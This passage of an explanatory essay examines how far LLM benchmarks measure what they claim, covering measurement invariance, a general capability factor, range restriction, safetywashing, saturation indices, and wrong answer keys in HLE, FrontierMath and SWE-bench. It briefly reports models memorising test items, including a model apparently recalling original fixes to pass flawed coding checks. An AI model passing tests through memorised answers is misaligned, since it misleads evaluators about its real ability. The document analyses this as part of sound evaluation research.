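
Memorisation can break invariance. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and its true accuracy is *a*, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. With no answers memorised, the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1; with 20% memorised, they are 0.2 and 0.8. The test then overstates the ability of the contaminated models and understates the differences between them. Practice with a format can also shift the intercept. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, small and older models knew more than their initial scores on MMLU's lettered questions indicated.

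Comparisons between people and language models have found clear differences. Sühr and colleagues examined a personality-test item meant to measure open-mindedness by asking whether the respondent is inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait accounted for about 6%. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating repeated answers from one model as a population is debatable, but other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different people, did not produce invariance either.

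*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested eleven people and ten models on a task in which the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one. The people averaged 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures, and nearly full marks across the task when they could see a record of their moves. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even with the full record. GPT-5 rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the text contained no new information about the boxes. The task was hard for people because they had to remember their moves and for models because they had to work from a picture, so the same low score would reflect different weaknesses in the two groups.

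Invariance may also fail among language models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) warns that the usual analyses assume the same loadings for every model tested, though a question may work differently from one model to another. Psychologists call this differential item functioning when it occurs between groups of equal ability.

Direct tests of invariance between small and large models are hard to find. Sühr and colleagues do not test for invariance, but they argue that researchers cannot assume it between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. Zhong and colleagues' study of BERT provides some indirect evidence. The largest version did far worse than a small one on nearly 4% of MNLI questions, although it did better overall. If every loading is positive and both groups have the same loadings and intercepts,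 the more able group should do better on every question. The questions on which the largest version did worse must therefore either have negative loadings, as wrongly labelled questions would, or work differently in small and large models. They are few enough that the overall comparison could still be roughly right.

A proper test would estimate τ and λ separately for small and large models, then check whether forcing them to be equal makes the equation fit significantly worse. This would require many models of each size, but Sühr and colleagues note that most of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a few pretrained ones. Questions that every large model gets right would also be useless, because the loading λ can't be estimated without variation in the answers. If the small models were fine-tuned and the large ones prompted, a difference might come from the procedure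 rather than from size.

Even models of the same size can get similar scores for different reasons. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous misspellings. Which version did better depended on whether the right answer was option A or option C, which is unrelated to humour.

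### A general factor that follows model size

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables that could explain such correlations. If one variable accounts for most of the variation in scores that the benchmarks share, researchers call it a general factor, after the factor Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

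In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reports that Ilić and Gignac first tried to sort the tests into abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. This casts some doubt on Freiesleben's suggestion to begin with that theory, though he expected that it might need revision.

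Kearns did a similar analysis with 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. Parameter count explained 47% of the variation between models on this factor (R² = 0.474), more than on any other factor. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best understood as a proxy for size. To separate ability from size, he built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several abilities, and these determine the scores together with measurement error. In this model, three main factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

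However, the dominant factor broke up because Kearns had also changed the scale of the scores, not because of size. He changed the scale because accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, flattening near 0% and 100%. When he made only that change and left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. A straight-line equation had apparently forced different curves into a single factor. The same problem could affect a test of invariance, since a loading estimated where the curve is steep will be higher than one estimated near the ceiling, even if the test measures the same ability at both points.

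An ability can also be real and still correlate with model size. Children's vocabulary test scores rise with age, but the tests still measure vocabulary. Larger models may likewise have more of the ability being tested. Kearns's results show that the analysis needs to include size, but they don't establish that size alone explains the general factor. After he allowed for size in each task, the average correlation between tasks only fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

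Kearns then used both his model and an earlier method to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. He fitted the relation between abilities and scores on that task using the lowest-scoring 80% of models, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. His model had a lower average squared error (1.156 against 1.473) and was better on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task, which describes a person's day and asks when that person could have done something else. So it is too early to say that separating size from ability improves predictions.

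This exercise is also a rough check on whether a test works the same way in weak and strong models. On 13 of the 19 tasks, Kearns's model had a smaller error for the top fifth of models than for the models used to fit it. On the other six the error was larger, and on "Web of lies", a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, it was ten times as large. The relation between ability and score seems to have held for stronger models on most tasks but not on a few. Kearns divided the models by their scores on each task, not by size, so this is only weak evidence about invariance.

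### Whether the pattern has changed over time

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor has weakened, as would be expected if large models had begun to develop in different directions. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided them into four periods. For the models with complete scores on MMLU, GSM8K, the MATH competition problems and the programming test HumanEval, he calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the four scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. The share of variation it captured rose to 92% and then fell to 64%. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising in different techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

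The last period contains only four models, too few for a statistical test with four benchmarks, and Krakauer calls the apparent second factor in that period a descriptive observation. In the data for all periods combined, the first component stayed above 90% and its weights on the four tests hardly changed. Early models strongly influence those combined figures, so a recent change could be missed.

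The share can also fall without any change in what the tests measure. Suppose the correlation between an ability and a test score is *r*. If the spread of ability among the models shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size, while the loading and the random variation in scores stay the same, the correlation becomes

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Psychologists call this range restriction. With *r* = 0.90, ability accounts for 81% of the original variance in scores and everything else for 19%. If the spread of ability falls to 0.3 of its former size, ability contributes only 0.3² × 81%, or 7.3%, of the original variance, while the other 19% remains. The new correlation is 0.27/√0.2629, or 0.53. The test works as before, but the models are so alike in ability that chance and other influences account for most of the differences between their scores.

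Krakauer's figures are correlations between tests, which fall faster because both scores contain unrelated variation. For two tests that depend equally on one ability, the correlation falls from *r* to *ru*²/(1 − *r* + *ru*²). We can use this formula to work out how far the spread of ability would have to shrink, from its level in the period with the strongest general factor, to produce his figures.

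| Period | Models | Mean correlation between tests | Share of first component | Spread of ability that would give this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 1 (starting point) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.55 |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 0.29 |

The spread could plausibly have fallen to less than a third of its earlier size. Krakauer gives each model an index from 0 to 100 based on five tests. In the second period, the index ranges at least from 0 (Llama 2 70B Chat) to 58 (GPT-4). In the last period, both OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 score 100. Average scores on the five tests had already risen from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, which left the models less room to differ.

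Krakauer answers a related objection, that later models are better at everything and so inflate the correlations. He argues that the decline between periods must be real divergence because models within a period appeared only months apart. But models released at about the same time can still have a wide or narrow spread of ability, and his argument does not account for that. He also reports that the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 0.92 to 0.13 once he removed the general component. With only seven models in each period, a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.8.

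Range restriction also weakens Sühr and colleagues' comparison between people and GPT-4. Their loadings, 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, are standardised, so they depend on how much the trait varies within each group. If open-mindedness varied about a third as much across GPT-4's 100 sets of answers as it did across the 470 people, range restriction alone would lower the loading from 0.60 to 0.25. GPT-4's answers did vary little, since the researchers had to drop 18 items that it always answered the same way. An invariance test avoids this problem by comparing unstandardised loadings, measured in points of score per unit of ability, which do not change when the spread is narrower.

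More recent data show that a general factor is still strong. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard from 6 July 2026, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores to include, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variation among these 96. In a separate factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

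Most developers of leading models no longer publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half of the variation between models on the first factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points, but the size of this effect is very uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point increase to a 32.7-point drop.

Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure anything distinct, and got different results from two standard methods. The factor analysis showed no separate factor for them. But when Zhu hid each one in turn and predicted it from the other benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a single average score. Three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.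 A general factor can therefore dominate even when the benchmarks contain some further information.

None of these factor studies compares τ and λ between small and large models. Krakauer's decline might reflect a real change in large models, but a narrower range of ability would produce the same figures. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could choose small and large models with a similar spread of ability, use questions that neither group finds trivial or impossible, and compare the loadings in their original units.

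### Safety tests that follow general capability

A strong general factor is a particular problem for safety benchmarks, because developers may present a higher score as progress on safety when the model has only become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing". They summarised the general capability of dozens of models by the first principal component of their scores on standard benchmarks, then compared it with their scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general capability and with the computation used in training.

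The safety tests may still be valid despite this result. A more capable model may be more truthful because it knows more, for instance, and it should then score higher on a truthfulness test. But the result makes agreement between safety tests much less informative. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and nothing else in common, they will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, with each other. A researcher who saw only the 0.81 might conclude that both measure the same safety trait.

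To support that conclusion, the researcher would have to show that the two tests still agree among models of equal capability. The researcher could also use Zhu's prediction method to check whether one safety test helps predict the other once general capability is already in the prediction. Both checks need models that differ in safety but are similar in capability. A small model from 2019 and a large one from 2026 differ too much in general capability for either check.

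## How ceilings and wrong answer keys stop a test from separating models

A test can measure the same ability in every model and still fail to rank them if they all get nearly every question right. Most questions then provide almost no information about which model is better. As scores rise, mistakes in the answer key also account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

### What an easy question contributes

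Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a language model answers a question correctly is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability.

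Item information is how much one answer contributes to an estimate of θ. It equals *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when *P* is one half. *Efficiency*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on designing AI tests, explains that if a model gets a question right 99% of the time, the tester learns almost nothing new from its answer. Information adds up across questions, as long as the answers are independent once ability is fixed. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

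On a question with discrimination *a* = 1.5 and difficulty *b* = 0, a model with ability θ = 0 is right half the time, and the information is 1.5² × 0.25, or 0.56. A model with θ = 3 is right 98.9% of the time, and the information is only 0.024. With 100 such questions, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.13 for the weaker model and 0.64 for the stronger one. The tester would need about 2,300 questions to measure the stronger model as precisely as the weaker one.

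As accuracy scores approach 100%, the gaps between models shrink faster than the scores' standard errors. Suppose two models differ by half a unit of ability. If their abilities are 0 and 0.5, they score 50% and 68% on these questions, and on a 500-question test that gap is almost six times its standard error. If their abilities are 3 and 3.5, they score 98.9% and 99.5%, and the gap is about the same size as its standard error, so the weaker model could easily come out ahead.

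Sharper questions don't help a test last longer. Raising *a* from 1.5 to 3 makes a question four times as informative about a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty. But for the model with θ = 3, the information falls to 0.0011, less than a twentieth of what the question provided at *a* = 1.5.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so they lose information gradually. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this process with a simplified economic model in which a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading systems. As those systems improve, only the hardest questions remain useful. The model assumes that replacing these questions gets more expensive because few people can write them. The paper also uses "validity" to mean discriminative power, which encourages a confusion between the two that is common in this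 debate.

### When a leaderboard counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better kind of model might still score higher. Reaching human level is not enough for saturation, because models that outscore people can still differ measurably from one another.

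Their saturation index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, on a test of *n* questions:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^α]

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. When the gap is small relative to the noise, *S* is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. With α = 1, the denominator is the ordinary standard error of a difference between two accuracies. They set α to 0.5, which treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22 questions, because benchmark sizes range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand and they did not want size to dominate the index.

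The index was calculated for 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly because major developers used them in reports published between January 2022 and November 2025. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60, and very high on 14. That share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older group goes back to BERT's time, while the younger group was built when large models were already common. If tests designed for small models were unusually prone to saturation, the difference should have been larger.

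In a regression that included all the recorded properties, benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Popularity added little after controlling for age. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

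Part of the effect of test size comes from the formula itself, which includes *n*. If a test's top scores are 98% and 96%, going from 500 questions to 2,000 lowers the index from 0.86 to 0.73, even if the models and the kind of question stay the same. It is less clear why a test's age predicts the index. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a familiar test, but acknowledge that their data cannot identify the cause. A simpler explanation, in terms of item response theory, is that the models' ability (θ) has risen while the questions' difficulty (*b*) has stayed the same.

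Their most surprising conclusion is that keeping test questions private does not seem to delay saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 7% to 93%, so private tests could have a large advantage or none. There is still good reason to expect that privacy alone won't prevent saturation, because a model that can't memorise the answers can still learn to solve the problems.

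### How far the label depends on a convention

The index depends heavily on the choice of α. For 500 questions with top scores of 98% and 96%, it is 0.86 (high saturation) when α is 0.5 and 0.03 (low saturation) when α is 1. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 multiplies *R*² by the square root of *n*, so readers can easily recalculate the paper's five worked cases.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 |
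|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

When Akhtar and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks kept the same label. They say that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, but in the table MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each move by three categories out of five. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but the claim that nearly half of them are saturated depends on the choice of α.

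Kaur's correction for shared templates treats a test as somewhat smaller than it looks, and there are sound reasons to do so. But taking the square root of *n* shrinks a 100-question test tenfold and a 2,500-question test fiftyfold, and nothing suggests that questions in larger tests depend on one another that much more.

The formula also assumes that the two models answered different questions, but they usually answer the same ones. On 500 questions, scores of 98% and 96% mean 10 errors and 20 errors. Suppose the weaker model misses the same 10 questions as the stronger one, plus another 10. The stronger model is then right on all 10 questions where they disagree. If the models were equally good, one or the other would win all 10 by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. If the errors barely overlap, the same two scores are much weaker evidence of a difference. Readers can't tell how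 much the errors overlap from a leaderboard that publishes only overall scores.

The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it doesn't separately check the second condition for saturation. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leading models scored only about 79%. It looks more stagnant than saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, and they call it stagnant in their discussion.

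They also point out that saturation can be good news, because models that score close to the ceiling of a valid test may have mastered the task. The test has then served its purpose, and a developer choosing between two models for that task can decide on price or speed. Scores on MATH-500 would suggest such mastery, but there is evidence that some models memorised its problems. Retiring a test is a problem when people assume the task is solved before anyone has checked the last few errors.

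### From 8% to 74% in under two years

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025 because leading models had become too good at tests like MMLU. Specialists around the world contributed its 2,500 questions, most of which require graduate-level knowledge. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

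HLE has been more useful for comparing the leading models as their scores have risen than it was at the start. If all its questions were equally difficult, *P*(1 − *P*) would have been 0.07 when the best score was 8%, peaked at 0.25 as scores passed 50%, and fallen to 0.19 at 74.2%. How useful a very hard benchmark becomes therefore depends on how soon models improve.

The test may not stay useful for long. In 22 months, the odds of a correct answer rose from about 1 to 11 to almost 3 to 1. At the same rate of growth, the best score would reach about 95% after another year. This estimate is rough because the two models were tested under different conditions, and the later one had tools. It also assumes that 95% is possible, which depends on how many answers in the key are correct.

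### What a few wrong keys do to a high score

Suppose a share *w* of a test's answer keys are wrong, and the scorer marks every response to those questions as an error. If a model's true error rate is *e*, its recorded error rate is *w* + (1 − *w*)*e*. The share of recorded errors that fall on wrongly keyed questions is *w* divided by the recorded error rate.

Wrong answer keys do little harm when models are weak, but they can account for most of a strong model's recorded errors. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that truly errs on 20% of questions has a recorded error rate of 22.4%, and wrongly keyed questions account for 13% of its recorded errors. A model that truly errs on 1% has a recorded error rate of 4.0%, and wrongly keyed questions account for 76% of its recorded errors. A perfect model would score 97%, and someone who didn't know about the wrong keys might conclude that it could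 still improve.

Wrong answer keys do less damage to rankings, because every model loses points on the same questions. But they can reverse a ranking if one model reproduces the key's wrong answers. A model with a true accuracy of 99% would score 96.0% on this test, while one with a true accuracy of 98% that had memorised the wrong answers would score 98.1% and rank first.

*BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that checks multiple-choice questions against rules teachers use when they write exams. The paper compares the rankings of ten models on 12 benchmarks with and without the flagged questions. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random did. Removing questions flagged for contamination or shortcuts did not change the order. This suggests that faulty questions affect rankings mainly when models have similar scores,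 though it is not a direct test of wrong answer keys, because most of the writing flaws concerned clarity or the difficulty of the wrong options.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which rechecked part of MMLU to produce MMLU-Redux, separates problems with the test's questions from problems with its recorded answers. Some questions refer to an earlier question that the model isn't shown, and some options were garbled in copying. Other questions have no right option, possibly because someone deleted it while cutting five options to four, or have two right options that mean the same thing. In the simplest cases, the key has the wrong letter. A more capable model can do little about any of these problems except guess what the person who wrote the key had in mind.

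Item response theory can help find questions with wrong answer keys. Better models are normally more likely to match the key, but if the key is wrong, they are less likely to match it than weaker models that make the same mistake. The question's estimated discrimination can then become negative.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses the theory to flag suspect questions without human labels. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious, the figure was 95%. Land traces many of the errors to older datasets whose labels were copied into later benchmarks without checking. Land also looks for models that agree with the wrong labels unusually often, which could catch the false leader in the example above.

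### The errors that remain after cleaning

If wrong answer keys explained all the remaining errors on an old test, a model that scored 95% might be perfect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this on samples from 15 older benchmarks, including GSM8K, the high-school mathematics questions in MMLU and the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the recorded answer if it was wrong and removed the question if it was ambiguous or contradictory. One contradictory GSM8K problem, for example, begins with ten stalls of cows and later mentions twenty.

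They removed 5 of 200 pronoun puzzles, 27 of 200 questions about tables and 352 of 600 questions about pictures. For GSM8K, their text gives an error rate of 5%, but their table lists 26 of 300 sampled questions as removed, or nearly 9%. These counts are minimums, since the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the key.

In four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues found more faulty questions than there were errors reported for leading models. Models must therefore have given the recorded answer to some of the faulty questions. They may have done so because the question was ambiguous and the recorded answer fitted the more natural reading, or because they had memorised the answer. Since a model can still get the point when the key is wrong or unclear, the calculation with 3% of wrong keys gives an upper estimate of the damage.

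Faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks. But even after the cleaning, on most of the tasks, none of the models tested, which were current in January 2025, got everything right. Several failed a puzzle in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, because they took "it" to be the pen. When a question asked for the second of two events, some models gave the first more than 85% of the time. Developers had dropped these tests because they believed only label noise was left, but their models were still making elementary mistakes.

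A recent benchmark suggests that this is still true of much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four similar prompts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed on every prompt in a family. Errors in reading pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers.

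The stricter score spreads the models out, but much of the extra spread follows from the arithmetic of requiring four correct answers. If failures are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets all four prompts right 88.5% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time does so 92.2% of the time. The gap grows from one point to 3.7 points. But with only 136 families, the standard error of a score also grows, from 0.7 to 2.7 points, so the two models are no easier to tell apart. The stricter score is still useful to someone who relies on a model for routine work, because they need to know how often it gets through a series of easy tasks without a mistake.

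### Why very hard tests contain so many errors

A benchmark maker who wants hard questions may keep only those that current models fail. This also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and current models can solve 80% of the others. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 correctly keyed questions and all 50 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

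HLE used a filter of this kind, followed by expert review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading, judged against the published literature. HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. These errors remained even though HLE's makers had already offered rewards for finding mistakes and removed the questions people reported. Chemistry and biology make up less than a fifth of HLE, and the error rate may differ in other subjects.

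Careful experts make mistakes at this level too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors, with 135 of the original 350 corrected and 12 removed. Before the correction, a model that solved every problem would have scored far below 100%, and a ranking of the best models would have depended partly on which ones happened to match the wrong answers.

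In September 2026, the HLE team released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge. The company now uses it in its main index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test, along with MATH-500. Cutting the test from 2,500 questions to 1,000 makes scores less precise, raising the standard error of an 80% score from 0.8 to 1.3 points. That loss of precision is worth accepting if many of the discarded questions had wrong answer keys.

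HLE-Diamond could still separate some of the leading models in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Claude's lead of 8 points is about four times its standard error, while the difference between the other two could easily be due to chance.

### A coding benchmark that marked working code as wrong

In a coding test, the answer key is usually a set of small programs that check the model's code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the project's code and has to write a fix that passes hidden checks, some of which come from a human programmer's original fix. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. This version, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

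Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden checks require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs, and its description mentions only one of them, but the checks cover all three.

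About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. If none of them were solvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from the test rather than the models. The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it doesn't show how many of the other 362 had checks that were too lenient.

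Some models nevertheless passed problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a detail from the project's release notes that the problem report did not require. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. When the checks require something the report leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that can only program well. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

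That recommendation did not last. On the newer test's 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then found faults in 200 of the tasks using mainly AI agents, and in 249 using a review in which five engineers examined each suspect task. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

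The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count of faults, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 that were counted as faulty. Overly lenient checks could explain about 30 of those passes. For the rest, the model satisfied overly strict checks or met requirements that the instructions omitted or contradicted, unless the audit flagged some sound tasks by mistake. Faulty tasks can raise or lower a score, and you can't tell from the pass rate alone which has happened.

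OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for tests that experienced programmers write specifically for evaluating models. Open-source contributors write tests to confirm that one particular change works, and they have no reason to make those tests accept every other correct solution.

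## Old tests that still work on large models, and new tests that fail on small ones

By 2024, developers had largely stopped testing new language models on the inference tasks of BERT's time. GPT-3's makers reported a low score on one of these tasks in 2020, but later release papers left them out. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked whether the tests were still useful by running five of them on six base models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models of different sizes.

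### Five inference tests on six newer models

All five tests use natural language inference, the task behind RTE. In MNLI and the older SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI's first sentences are photo captions. HANS is the diagnostic set on which copies of BERT differed so widely. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool the best models of the time, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. Madaan and colleagues used the third round. In αNLI, the model is given descriptions of two events and picks which of two explanations connects them better.

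Four of the five tests clearly separated the smaller models from the larger ones. The exception was αNLI, where Llama's 70-billion-parameter version already scored about 85% and the largest version did no better. ANLI left the most room for improvement. The larger models did far better on it than a fine-tuned BERT, but none got more than 70% right. Without at least one solved example in the prompt, the models did poorly on every test except αNLI.

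This is good evidence against the claim that tests from the small-model period can no longer separate large models. But the check was fairly easy, because the models in each family differed so much in size. Two leading models of similar ability would be harder to separate, since a score of 70% on the 1,200-item ANLI round has a standard error of 1.3 points.

Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them during training. The larger one began to improve on ANLI and αNLI after 250 billion tokens and overtook fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The smaller one was still at chance on MNLI, SNLI and HANS when training stopped at 2 trillion tokens. BERT, a much smaller model, scores about 84% on MNLI after fine-tuning, so the 8-billion-parameter model's result reflects the effect of prompting an undertrained model more than the difficulty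 of the questions.

The researchers had the training data for these two models, so they could search it for test items. They marked items as contaminated based on how much of each item appeared in the data in runs of eight tokens. Leaving out the marked items made almost no difference to the scores. Many MNLI and SNLI items overlapped with the data, probably because their first sentences came from public texts. This overlap does not mean that the data also contained the answers. Nearly every ANLI item had some overlap, so too few clean ones remained for a strict comparison. This kind of search also misses paraphrases, and the result covers only two models.

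### Errors on questions that people dispute

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the first sentence says that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the second calls annexing Cuba a great idea. The correct answer is listed as "contradiction", but the model answered "neither", as did 31 of 100 people.

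Those 100 answers come from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 human judgements on each of about 4,600 items from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. According to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), ChaosNLI's creators deliberately picked ambiguous items, such as those on which the original annotators had split three to two. The majority answer differed from the original key on 32% of the MNLI items. Scoring models against the majority answer instead raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 58% to 68% and the largest Llama's from 64% to 70%, but lowered one Mistral model's from 54% to 52%.

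If people split 69 to 31, a single correct answer hides part of what they think. Madaan and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of human answers with the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2,

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With entropy in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For the Cuba item, a model that gave "neither" a probability of 90% and "contradiction" 10% would have a divergence of 0.29 from the human answers.

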